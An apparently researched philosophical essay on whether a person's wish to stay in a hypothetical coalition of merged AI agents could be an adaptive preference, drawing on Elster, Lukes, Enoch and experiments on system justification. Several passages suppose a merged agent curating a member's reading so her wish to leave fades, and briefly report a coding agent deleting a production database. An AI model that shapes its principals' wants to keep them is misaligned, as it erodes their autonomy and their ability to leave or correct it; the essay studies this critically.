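# Adaptive preferences and a person's wish to leave an AI coalition

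## The merged agent, its members and the right to leave

An AI coalition is a group of people whose personal AI agents have merged into one agent that acts for all of them. None exists today. The idea comes from thinking about how AI systems might cooperate efficiently, and it raises the much older problem that people tend to come to want what they have. A person who joins a coalition may keep the right to leave it. But the merged agent selects much of what she reads and which options she sees, and over the years this may change whether she wants to leave. Her contentment might then be an adaptive preference, roughly one that she holds because of what was available to her. If so, it is unclear how much anyone can infer from her staying about how well the coalition serves her.

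### Delegates at the end of 2026

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user specifies. A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person, its principal. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (2024) sets a fairly high standard, requiring that a delegate can fully represent its user in complex affairs and in dealings with other people and agents.

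The products on sale in late 2026 fall short of that, but they are a step towards it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released an agent called Muse on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released agents that it calls dots. A user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). People already use similar assistants to book travel and cancel subscriptions.

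A third product, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, is a personal agent still in research preview. The demonstration on its page follows the owner of a café business who is about to open a new location. The agent has drawn up a checklist of 41 items. It reports that 33 are done or on track and that it is watching seven, and it brings one to the owner for a decision. This filtering matters more here than the bookings. The owner is paying for it, and it is also a small case of curation, an agent's selection of the information and options that reach a person.

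Delegates have also begun to deal with one another, at least in experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in an office marketplace. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking their principals for approval. In a sequel with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), each agent learned its principal's taste in a chat of about five minutes. Its ranking of the books then agreed with the principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get about half. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. So a delegate may already give up a little of what its principal wants for the sake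 of a group.

That is still a long way from a merger. Every agent in these markets had one principal. OpenAI gives each user a single dot and, as Fried noted, so far only envisions teams of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy." It says agents work together well when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

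### Why delegates might merge

The basic argument for merging predates all these products. Dai (2008), in a short mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they save some of those costs but add others, since somebody has to keep the larger firm's managers and staff working for the firm and not for themselves.

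Two AI systems face the same choice, and Dai thought merging would suit them much better than it suits companies. They would build a new AI, give it a weighted average of their two goals and transfer all their information and assets to it. They would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI pursues the agreed goal, and they would have no managers to monitor afterward.

This carries over fairly easily to personal delegates. Thousands of separate delegates would put effort into haggling over rents, insurance and childcare, which a single merged agent would not need to do. Commitments also get firmer. If one delegate does a favour now in return for a favour next year, the other may not deliver, or its principal may overrule it, whereas a merged agent plans both halves of the exchange. It can also plan with everyone's money and information, including information that separate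 delegates would have kept from each other.

What a member gives up is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Write u₁ for how well an outcome serves the first member, u₂ for the second, and so on, and w₁, w₂ for the weights on which their delegates settled. The merged agent then picks whatever makes

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

as large as possible. Suppose there are two members with equal weights, and two options. One option is worth 7 to each of them. The other is worth 4 to the first member and 12 to the second. A delegate of the first member would hold out for the 7. The merged agent compares an average of 7 with an average of 8, and takes the option that leaves the first member three points worse off. This needn't be unfair. She may have joined expecting to lose some decisions of this kind and win others, and to come out well ahead overall. But no agent is now working for her alone.

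Dai added that the merged AI would combine its makers' beliefs about the world in the same way as their goals. So a member also loses an agent whose probability estimates match her own or her former delegate's. In the vocabulary of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), she has moved from single/single delegation, in which one person relies on one AI system, to multi/single delegation, in which several people rely on the same system. She keeps a weight in the merged agent's goal and whatever property the terms of the merger leave in her name. She may also keep a right of exit, which would let her withdraw from the coalition and have her own agent again.

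There are reasons to doubt that any of this will happen. Dai's argument concerns AI systems with explicit goals that can be averaged, but present delegates work from rough guesses about what their principals want, and averaging those is less attractive. Separate agents might also get many of the gains without merging. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), for example, considers auctions as a way for agents to divide resources fairly and settle conflicting preferences.

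The right to leave is itself an obstacle to merging. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI which a human can shut down or alter could seemingly not merge with another AI that humans cannot control in the same way. A right to leave seems to create a milder version of this problem, because the other members cannot fully count on resources that one of them may take back. Suitable terms might solve this. Every member could hold the same right, and the merged agent could keep running after an exit, without the departing member and her share. Still, a coalition with exits is looser than the merger Dai had in mind, and each departure leaves the remaining members with less.

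### Ines

Ines is thirty-four and restores furniture in her own workshop. Her delegate proposes to merge with the delegates of about twenty thousand other people, and she agrees. The terms allow her to leave at any time on thirty days' notice. If she leaves, the coalition must pay out her share of the pooled money, hand over her records and set her up with an agent that works only for her.

Before she joins, she writes down that she would want to leave if she no longer chose her own commissions, or if nearly everyone she saw in an ordinary week was a member. She gives a copy of this to her sister, who is not joining.

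Ten years later both conditions hold. The merged agent assigns Ines her commissions and does it well, and nearly all her friends are members. When her sister shows her the note, Ines remembers writing it but wants to stay. She thinks she worried about the wrong things at thirty-four. She likes her work and her friends, and life outside the coalition seems lonely and full of paperwork to her. The merged agent chose most of what she has read about life outside in those ten years, though we can suppose that none of it was false.

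Nothing in this story shows that anything has gone wrong. Ten years is a long time, and Ines's note was a guess about membership, written before she had ever been a member. Such changes are also ordinary. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 papers and cite evidence that the preferences users state at the start of a session often diverge from their later behaviour and drift over time. They recommend that agents follow a user's current behaviour and not rely on what she reported at the start. That is surely good advice for most agents. In Ines's case, the merged agent would be setting her note aside because of wants that it may itself have helped to produce.

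### Permission, means and wish

Three different things could keep Ines in the coalition, and it is easy to run them together.

She might lack permission. The terms might forbid withdrawal, or allow it only with the consent of the other members.

She might be allowed to leave but lack the means. After ten years she may have no customers of her own and no savings outside the pool. The makers of present agents already expect a small-scale version of this. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026) relays reporting from The Verge that the companies count on agents' place in daily routines to tie users more closely to their services. The means can also fail when someone tries to intervene. From 695 documented incidents, Wang and colleagues concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, and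 not only on the underlying model. A journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him could close the window, but a company founder whose coding agent deleted a production database learned of it when the data was gone. Agreements among agents may be even harder to interrupt, a worry that *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) raises about delegates that coordinate well. If Dai was right that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one, a member who left could find very little outside it.

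Or she might have both permission and the means to leave, but not want to. Ines is in this position, since the terms allow her to leave and cover the cost.

People know roughly how to give members permission and the means to leave. They can write exit clauses, hold money in trust, require that records be portable and let a court enforce all of it. These measures let Ines leave if she wants to, but they don't make her want to. For the right to protect her from a bad membership, she must first notice that the membership has turned bad, and noticing must make her want to leave. Both steps depend on what she knows and what she cares about, which the merged agent has done much to shape.

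People can fail to notice that they are getting a worse deal even when nobody is trying to stop them from noticing. In two of the four parallel markets of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned participants a stronger or a weaker model as their agent, without telling them which. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. These were volunteers from a single company, trading small things for a week, and nobody had changed what they wanted. But they lacked the information they needed to be dissatisfied, and Ines is in a similar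 position with much more at stake.

Some protections do not depend on what a person wants. A legal limit on working hours protects even an employee who would gladly work longer. A right to leave has to be invoked, so it depends on the member wanting to go. That dependence also weakens the right as a threat. A merged agent that stands to lose Ines's share if it serves her badly has a reason to serve her well, but only so far as bad service would make her want to leave. If it could keep her by changing her wants, the threat would lose much of its force. This does not show that it would have an incentive to change them.

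One could reply that a right to leave has a more modest purpose, which is to ensure that no one stays against her will. It does this for Ines, and being able to get out the moment she wants to is valuable. But people also tend to treat the right as a guarantee that the coalition is good for its members, because they could leave and haven't. That inference requires the members' wants to be reasonably independent of the coalition.

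### Preference, option set and consent

Ines prefers staying to leaving if she ranks staying higher when she compares the two. Her preference is distinct from what she does, since she could stay out of fear while preferring to leave, and from how much she enjoys her life, since she could enjoy it and still prefer another. Because she compares membership with life outside as she pictures it, her preference can change if she comes to care about different things, or if she pictures life outside differently, even if she cares about the same things.

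Ines's option set can mean either the courses of action open to her or those she believes are open. She can always leave on thirty days' notice. But suppose that three restorers who belong to no coalition are looking for a fourth to share a workshop two streets away, and she never hears of it. She still knows she can leave, but the prospect seems vague and rather bleak because she doesn't know about the workshop that might have tempted her. The merged agent can narrow what she believes is open without removing any of her actual options.

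Consent is permission for something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. An agent that ran a stranger's money and chose her work without asking would wrong her. Ines's agreement is supposed to make this permissible in her case, and if it does, it is valid consent. Theories disagree about what validity requires, but the standard example of invalid consent is a signature won by threats or lies, and Ines's case involves neither. She signed at thirty-four and has since consented mainly by not leaving, so her continued consent depends on the wish that is in doubt.

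This leaves two questions. The first is whether the merged agent will shape what Ines wants. That is a causal question, and since no merged agent exists, the evidence has to come from people in other situations, present AI systems and models. The second is whether her continued consent is genuine if the agent does shape her wants. Experiments alone can't answer that. Parents, friends and employers shape everyone's wants, and hardly anyone concludes that all consent is void, so Ines's consent could be genuine even if the agent influenced her. Her consent could also be defective without any such influence, for example if she never understood how small a weight her delegate had accepted for her.

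## How unavailable options change what people want

Whether a merged agent could change what Ines wants depends partly on how people's wants adapt to what they can get. The standard account comes from *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. It starts from a fable in which a hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a trellis, can't reach them, and decides they are too green to be worth eating. The chapter *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016 edition) opens with La Fontaine's version, which ends with the question of whether this wasn't better than complaining.

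The fox is better off in one way, since he no longer longs for grapes he can't reach. This becomes a problem when somebody uses his wants to decide who should get grapes. He would seem to lose nothing by getting none, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls wants that arise in this way adaptive preferences.

### A drive, not a decision

Elster described the process in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), a slightly different version of the same chapter. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with. The strain triggers a process that relieves it, usually by lowering the person's opinion of what she can't get. This happens "behind my back", in Elster's phrase, meaning that she doesn't decide on it and may not notice it. He calls the force at work a drive, and his example is the drive to reduce cognitive dissonance,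 the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for uncomfortable conflict among a person's own attitudes.

People can also change their wants on purpose. Suppose Ines had noticed at thirty-six how much she resented having her commissions assigned, thought the resentment pointless while she remained a member, and set about learning to enjoy the work. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with Stoics and Buddhists. Ines would be acting on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have.

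Planning and adaptation also tend to produce different wants. A person who plans can aim to want exactly what she can get, or slightly more, while adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving her wanting less than she could get. Adaptation usually makes the unavailable option seem worse, while planning usually makes the available one seem better. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may try to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. These are only tendencies, so Elster thought one generally has to look at how the want formed.

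### Two objections to counting satisfied wants

Elster criticized the versions of utilitarianism that judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, which is also the obvious way to judge a coalition. He asked what happens when the arrangement has produced those wants. His example was the Industrial Revolution, simplified to three states of society: life before industry, industrial life as it was, and a fairer industrial society that did not yet exist. Before industry, people liked the life they had best. Industry then raised their wants, so that they preferred industrial life to the old life, and the fairer version to both.

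Elster's first objection is that the theory fails to give a decision on whether industrialisation was a good thing. People prefer the old life when they judge by their old wants and the new life when they judge by their new ones, so knowing only how they rank the two isn't enough to settle the question.

Elster's other objection is that utilitarianism may give a bad answer when it has more information. Suppose satisfaction can be measured, and that people scored 8 in the old life with their old wants but only 6 in industrial life with more ambitious ones (the numbers are invented). Adding up satisfaction then favours the old life, although nobody would now go back to it. Elster found this unacceptable because the old contentment came from resignation. He thought that some gains in autonomy, roughly the extent to which a person's wants are her own, must be worth some loss of satisfaction.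 Otherwise, he argued, it would be fine to solve social problems with large doses of tranquillisers.

He admitted that some of the new frustration might come from unrealistic hopes rather than higher wants, and that a utilitarian could reasonably discount that part. The two causes are hard to separate, since people who want something badly tend to overrate their chances of getting it.

Both objections apply to Ines. At thirty-four she preferred choosing her own commissions to being a member and having them assigned. At forty-four she seems to prefer the reverse, so we can't judge the coalition by her preferences alone. If she is also more content than she used to be, judging by satisfaction will favour the coalition, regardless of how she became content. Elster concluded that "ethics needs history". We need to know where a want came from to decide how much weight it deserves.

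### Comparing preferences under two option sets

Elster also proposed a formal condition, "quite tentatively", for preferences to count as autonomous. Take two option sets, S₁ and S₂. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when her options are S₁, and x P₂ y if she does so when they are S₂. Then there should be no x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Here x and y can be any options, including ones she cannot have. When her available options change, a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference must not be reversed. For example, when the fox turns away from the grapes, he should not also reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries.

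In Elster's own example of a violation, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have called that a truly Stoic mastery of self.

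Ines might lead one of three lives. In W, she shares a workshop outside the coalition with other restorers and chooses her own commissions. In M, she is a member and the merged agent assigns her commissions. In A, she works outside alone, with little company and a lot of paperwork. Suppose that all three were open to her at thirty-four and that she ranked W first, M second and A last. At forty-four, she has never heard of the three restorers who are looking for a fourth, so she thinks her only options are M and A, and she picks M.

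That choice doesn't violate Elster's condition, because she always ranked M above A. The condition concerns how she now ranks W, which she believes she can't have, and her sister could find out by asking. If Ines says she would leave for such a workshop, her ranking hasn't changed, and the merged agent has kept her only by keeping her ignorant. If she says either life would suit her, her strict preference has become indifference, which Elster allows. If she says she would stay even if such a workshop existed, her preference has reversed from W P₁ M to M P₂ W, which Elster's condition excludes.

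Even a reversal is not conclusive. Ines may have learned from ten years of assigned work that it suits her, and the formula does not distinguish this from resignation.

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, found that Elster's formal condition can conflict with his other sign of autonomy, which is that a person most wants something outside her option set and so evidently hasn't adapted her wants to her options. In the Industrial Revolution example, people come to want a fairer society that they can't have, which suggests autonomy, but they also reverse their ranking of the old life and the industrial one, which violates the formal condition. Mongin also objected that the condition requires people to rank options they may barely understand, such as a villager ranking industrial society before industrialisation. Ines's early ranking was likewise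 partly a guess, so its reversal is weaker evidence than the formal condition implies.

### Can a want be adaptive if she is free to leave?

Elster's essay offers a simpler test, which Ines seems to pass. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it or not, then her want does not come from adapting to necessity, though it may have some other disreputable source. Ines wants to stay, and she knows that she may stay or leave on thirty days' notice. So it seems that her wish to stay cannot be adaptive, and that no coalition with an honest exit clause could be faulted for producing adaptive preferences.

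This is too quick, because leaving could lead to many different lives, including the shared workshop and the lonely one, and Ines knows that she is free to have only some of them. Elster accepted that wants can adapt to a situation as the person perceives it. Ines knows about the exit clause, so it is implausible that she wants to stay because she feels locked in. But she could still have lost interest in independent work among colleagues because she thinks nobody offers it. She also cannot in fact be a member and choose her own commissions. If she has stopped caring about that, she has lost one of her reasons to leave.

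Mongin distinguishes preferences that depend on what a person is able to have from preferences that depend on the situation she is in. Someone who can travel freely but prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris while living in London, has the second kind, because only his location changes and his options stay the same. Some of Ines's preferences may also be of this kind, although she favors what she has over what she lacks. She has grown attached to her friends and routines, and might have done so whatever else was open to her. Elster regarded the difference as only conceptual and said, for short, that situations shape preferences. It matters more for a member with a right to leave, because fondness for her actual life is a much less worrying reason to stay than resignation.

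### Learning, false hope and forbidden fruit

Learning can reverse a preference as thoroughly as adaptation can. Elster discussed a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city, moves, and then prefers it. If the labourer returned to the countryside and came to prefer it again, the change was probably habituation. If he still preferred the city, he had probably learned something about it. The test is imperfect, because addiction can be irreversible too. Elster also did not think that people should try everything. He argued that people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country, but would have "less substance as persons".

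A person may also change her beliefs about an option rather than her tastes. Elster imagined somebody who fails to get a promotion. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a comforting but false belief. He might decide that the top job is not worth having, which is adaptation. Or he might rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job leaves him, which is character planning. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, called the title case slightly inaccurate because the fox has a false belief about the grapes. If the fox had only stopped wanting them, he would not have been mistaken about them.

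False hope and adaptation can look alike at first because both reduce frustration, but they may differ later. A well-known study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. One explanation is that some soldiers' promotions gave the others inflated hopes. Another, suggested by Elster, is that promotion had become common enough for soldiers to stop suppressing their wish for it. Either explanation could also apply if Ines's friends became restless after several members had left and done well.

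Wanting something because it is forbidden is the opposite of adaptation. Elster called such wants counteradaptive and thought them less troublesome for ethics, because a person who gets over them becomes both more autonomous and more satisfied. A right to leave may therefore reduce the wish to leave in one innocent way. A member who would have longed to leave a coalition that held her by force may lose that longing when she learns that she can go.

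People sometimes also restrict their own options because of what they already want, as when they marry partly so that they won't leave each other on a whim. Elster called this precommitment. The restriction may later start to sustain the want, so that each is partly a cause of the other. Mongin gives the case of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front, perhaps hoping that danger will make him brave. A person who joined a coalition hoping to become more sociable would be another mixed case.

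### Does the category cover curation?

Elster distinguished adaptation, which comes from within the person, from manipulation by other people. He was responding to an earlier edition of a book by the political theorist Steven Lukes, who had written that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have, for example by controlling information. Elster thought Lukes had conflated two claims. The first is that rulers deliberately make their subjects content, which Elster considered probably false because rulers succeed in this only when they are not trying to. The second is that subjects become content because it suits their rulers. Elster argued that they instead become content because they would find frustration unbearable. He condemned manipulation more readily than adaptation.

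Curation involves both an act by another agent and a change within Ines. The merged agent leaves the shared workshop out of what Ines reads, and she then loses interest in a kind of life she thinks she cannot have. Elster's category covers her loss of interest, whatever narrowed her view of her options. It would not cover material that works on her tastes directly, such as years of carefully picked stories that make independent work seem a little pathetic.

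The hardest case for Elster is an agent that narrows what a member sees so that she will adapt. In the second edition of *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2005) replied to Elster that he saw no reason why manipulation couldn't produce adaptive preferences, though he agreed that one needs evidence and mustn't assume that whoever gains from people's resignation has caused it. He added that power can shape desires without anybody intending it, and that feedback may encourage attitudes that happen to suit the powerful. Lukes's position seems stronger where AI is concerned. Elster's scepticism drew on Paul Veyne's history of authority in the ancient world, and a merged agent that observes how each member responds to what it shows her would have means that no ancient ruler had. It might also keep showing members whatever had coincided with their staying, without planning to make anyone resigned.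 This is conjecture, since nobody has built such an agent.

The term has since taken on a wider meaning. The philosopher David Enoch notes in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) that it isn't clear whether Elster's original sense applies to oppression, although cases of oppression are now central to the discussion. In a typical case, a woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and she prefers it that way. In the wider sense, now common, an adaptive preference is a preference for an available option over an unavailable one, held because one is available and the other isn't. Who made the option unavailable doesn't matter in this sense, and curation can certainly produce such preferences.

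### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster thought adaptation bad for autonomy and character planning mostly harmless, but he never defined autonomy. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Colburn argued that Elster therefore could not explain the difference, and rejected three explanations that Elster's remarks suggest. The first is that adaptation is a causal process, but planning is causal too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but people also come to want food or sleep unconsciously, and this doesn't make them less autonomous. The third is that planning starts from a desire about one's own desires, but such a desire may itself be suspect. Marilyn Friedman's example is a wife whose upbringing has made her want to have only obedient desires, and who therefore suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes.

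Colburn begins the repair by defining an autonomous person as one who decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She fails to decide for herself when her commitments are under covert influence, meaning that their explanation is hidden from her and would no longer explain them if it were not hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the trick may still want some. But she then either has other reasons for wanting it or regards the desire as an alien craving, so the hidden frames alone no longer explain a want that she sincerely takes as her own.

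Colburn held that adaptation is always covert. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. Character planning, by contrast, is never covert, because the person knows what she is doing and why.

The proposal treats both the cinema's trick and the fox's change of heart as covert, although the first is manipulation from outside and the second comes from within. For Ines, it is therefore enough to ask whether the explanation for her contentment could still hold if she knew it, without working out how much of that contentment the agent produced and how much she produced herself. Her ignorance alone doesn't make the influence covert. If she has never wondered who picks her reading, but would feel the same about membership after seeing everything the agent left out, then the influence isn't covert, because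 it didn't depend on the selection being hidden.

It also allows a defence of the coalition. A person who has failed to change herself by open means might ask an expert to change her covertly. Colburn counts this as character planning, because she made the crucial decision openly even though the methods were covert. The same would be true of a member who joined the coalition in order to be changed. It is not true of Ines, who joined for help with her affairs and wrote a note about the changes she did not want.

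Adaptation may not always have to be covert. Holton's fox holds no false belief and has just stopped wanting grapes. He could calmly say that he lost interest when he found he couldn't reach them, and that he is glad of the change. This explanation seems to hold even when he knows it. Colburn could reply that the fox has in effect endorsed the change, so it no longer threatens his autonomy, but that would mean some adaptation is not covert. Colburn warned that his repair will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently.

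### Enoch's narrower definition

Enoch asked what makes a preference adaptive in an interesting sense. His main example is a teenager whose first choice is to compose great music, followed by being a philosopher and then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law isn't adaptive, because she had it all along. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, and would do so even if she could have been a great composer. Likewise, Ines's preference for membership over lonely work outside isn't evidence of adaptation unless she also prefers membership to the good independent life that she thinks she can't have.

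To be adaptive, a preference must also reflect more than the hardship of choosing the alternative. A fox who could get the grapes only by an exhausting climb may sensibly walk away while still thinking they are delicious. Enoch applies this to a woman in a polygamous community who has a fairly abstract right to leave. If she stays because leaving would bring her too much hardship, her preference may be rational and not adaptive, even if that hardship is unjust.

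An adaptive preference also cannot rest on an ordinary false belief. Enoch gives the example of a poorly paid shop worker who votes as he does because he wrongly thinks he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity. The fox also has a false belief, that the grapes are sour, but he formed it because they were out of reach, which is no evidence about their taste. His belief is therefore itself adaptive, and his preference still counts as adaptive. Enoch was unsure whether one could say something similar of the shop worker.

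This last refinement matters a lot for curation. If Ines thinks life outside is lonely because nearly everything she has read about it was gloomy, she has drawn a natural conclusion from a skewed sample. On Enoch's definition, that looks more like misinformation than adaptation, even if every item she read was true. Much of what people fear from a merged agent may therefore not be adaptive preference in the strict sense. It could be just as bad for Ines, but accurate information would be more likely to correct it.

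The remaining cases are preferences that changed for an odd kind of reason. Normally a person stops wanting something because she finds out that it is less good than she thought, but in adaptation she stops because wanting it hurts. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because somebody has offered money for the belief. The money may make the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether the number is even. He does not conclude that people should avoid adapting, which may help them survive terrible circumstances, or that they are to blame for it. In his view, whether a preference is less autonomous depends on whether injustice helped to cause it, not on this oddity.

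### Why Ines may no longer want to leave

These distinctions yield several explanations of Ines's wish to stay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises two of them as possibilities: a platform may make leaving psychologically difficult, and an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated objective while narrowing her capacity to revise it. Ines may also have lost the skills to run a business after ten years without having to find a customer or quote a price. That would reduce her options without itself changing what she wants, though her wants could then adapt to the loss.

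More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Ines might at first stay because leaving is a nuisance, then stop reading about life outside, and after some years no longer care for it. The evidence in the table would therefore make some explanations more likely than others, but would rarely rule one out.

| Why she no longer wants to leave | Is it adaptive? | Evidence that would point to it |
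|---|---|---|
| She learned that membership is good | No | She can say what she found out, and she still prefers membership after a long spell outside with good options |
| Exit is costly | No | She still thinks a life outside would be better, and would go if somebody removed the cost |
| She was misinformed | Not if she drew her beliefs from what she was shown; yes if she believes the worst of life outside because it seems closed to her | Accurate news of the shared workshop changes her mind fairly quickly |
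| She adapted | Yes | She now ranks membership above the independent life she used to prefer, with no new information about either, and her old ranking returns once that life is open to her |
| She chose to change herself | No, this is character planning | She can describe the decision, preferably with a record from the time, and still approves of it |
| She lost the skills to live outside | Not by itself, though it may lead her to adapt | Her wish to leave revives with retraining or practical help |

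## What experiments show about people who stay

If people adapt in the way Elster described, someone who learns that she can't leave should come to think better of where she is, and someone who can still leave should stay more critical. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly on students and often in small groups. None of the participants belonged to an AI coalition or had ten years to adapt, as Ines has had. So the results can suggest what might happen to her, but not how strong the effect would be.

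### When leaving gets harder

*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), by University of Waterloo psychologists Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay, reports three experiments on people who expect to have trouble leaving. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one of them, with 28 Canadian women. Half read that moving out of Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. They all then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including a claim that men's starting salaries were 20% higher. The women who expected emigration to become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a problem with their country's system.

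The paragraph about emigration had nothing to do with pay, but it changed how the women explained a pay gap. For a coalition, this is the most worrying part of the result, because a member who felt stuck might excuse the terms of exit and also find reasons why it was fair that the merged agent gave the best commissions to somebody else.

The women may instead have inferred from the news about emigration policy that Canada was a different sort of country. To test this, the researchers reran the experiment with a text about Germany, and the effect vanished, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit*. Canadians don't have to live with German restrictions, so they had no need to reconcile themselves to them. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay concluded that a motive was behind the effect. In their third experiment, they replaced the country with the participants' own university,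 used a different measure of how far people defended it, and got a similar result.

In *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, Laurin (2008) proposed that people defend a system when it seems inevitable, either because it is hard to escape or because it is unlikely to change. In one experiment, 43 Canadians read forecasts about the share of women among top executives. Some read that it would barely change by 2010, and others read that it would rise or fall a lot. Laurin then asked how willing they were to support six programmes for disadvantaged groups, none of them aimed at women, and counted reluctance as a sign of defending the existing order. As predicted, people defended it more when they had read that the share would barely change.

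That version of the idea fits Ines better than the emigration experiments do. She can leave, but she may have come to see the coalition as a permanent part of her life. In a review of fifteen years of this research, Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) list dependence and inescapability among the circumstances that tend to make people defend the status quo. After ten years, Ines depends on the merged agent for her work and money, so she could have a motive to think well of it even though the exit clause is intact.

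Laurin also pointed to research on couples showing that people who see poor alternatives to their partner tend to be more committed, and that committed people tend to judge a partner's lapses more kindly and hold rosier views of the relationship. Their situation is fairly similar to that of a coalition member who thinks life outside is lonely and full of paperwork. But couples differ in many ways besides their alternatives, so this research is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would be.

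These findings concern how people judge the place they are in. The emigration experiments did not measure whether anyone's wish to leave had faded, so a woman in them could have excused the pay gap while still planning to emigrate. The experiments are evidence for only one step towards an adaptive preference, in which a person thinks better of what she has.

Other findings seem to point the opposite way. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a series of studies in which Americans who thought people had ample opportunity to change their place in society defended the status quo more than those who thought people were mostly stuck. The two results may be compatible, because people stuck at the bottom of a society have a grievance against it, while people who can't leave it have a reason to come to terms with it. Believing that a system offers opportunity is also already a favourable belief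 about it. But someone in a coalition could be stuck in both ways. If Ines thought the agent would never give her better commissions and that she had nowhere else to go, we could not predict from these studies whether she would end up resentful or resigned.

### When leaving stays possible

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested the prediction that people are less satisfied with something they can still exchange. They offered Harvard students a short course in black-and-white photography. Each student took twelve pictures of things that mattered to them at the university and learned to print two of the pictures in a darkroom. The experimenter then asked the student to give up one print, supposedly as a sample of student work for the project's headquarters in England.

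The experimenter told some students that their choice was final and that the print they gave up would be sent away immediately. Others were told that it would stay for a few days, that they could easily swap the prints, and that the experimenter would phone to check before posting it. The students rated how much they preferred one print to the other beforehand and again a few days later. Their preference for the print they had kept grew more if they couldn't swap it. The difference looked much the same about a week later, when no one could swap any more, but by then it was only marginally significant.

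This comparison included 13 students who couldn't swap and 12 who could. Only one student swapped, and Gilbert and Ebert left that student out of the analysis. The others who could swap liked their prints less because of an option they never used. They apparently didn't notice, since the two groups were about equally glad to be in the condition they were in. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the option to make any difference.

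Gilbert and Ebert acknowledged a flaw in the design. Students knew whether their choice was final before they made it, so those who couldn't change their minds may have chosen more carefully and been happier for that reason. To address this, a second experiment had students rank nine art posters, pick either their third or fourth choice to take home, and only then learn whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the students with a final choice had moved their poster up the ranking by 0.71 of a place on average, while the others had hardly moved theirs.

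Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. The version that allowed exchanges was preferred by 66.3%, and 84.3% thought the average student would prefer it too. Most students therefore wanted the version in which people liked their posters less, so what people want can differ from what they later like.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is close to Elster's. People first try to change what they don't like and, when they can't, find ways to like it. Gilbert and Ebert quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that all people sooner or later accommodate themselves to "whatever becomes their permanent situation". An open option hinders this process, because someone still deciding whether to keep a thing goes on looking for faults in it.

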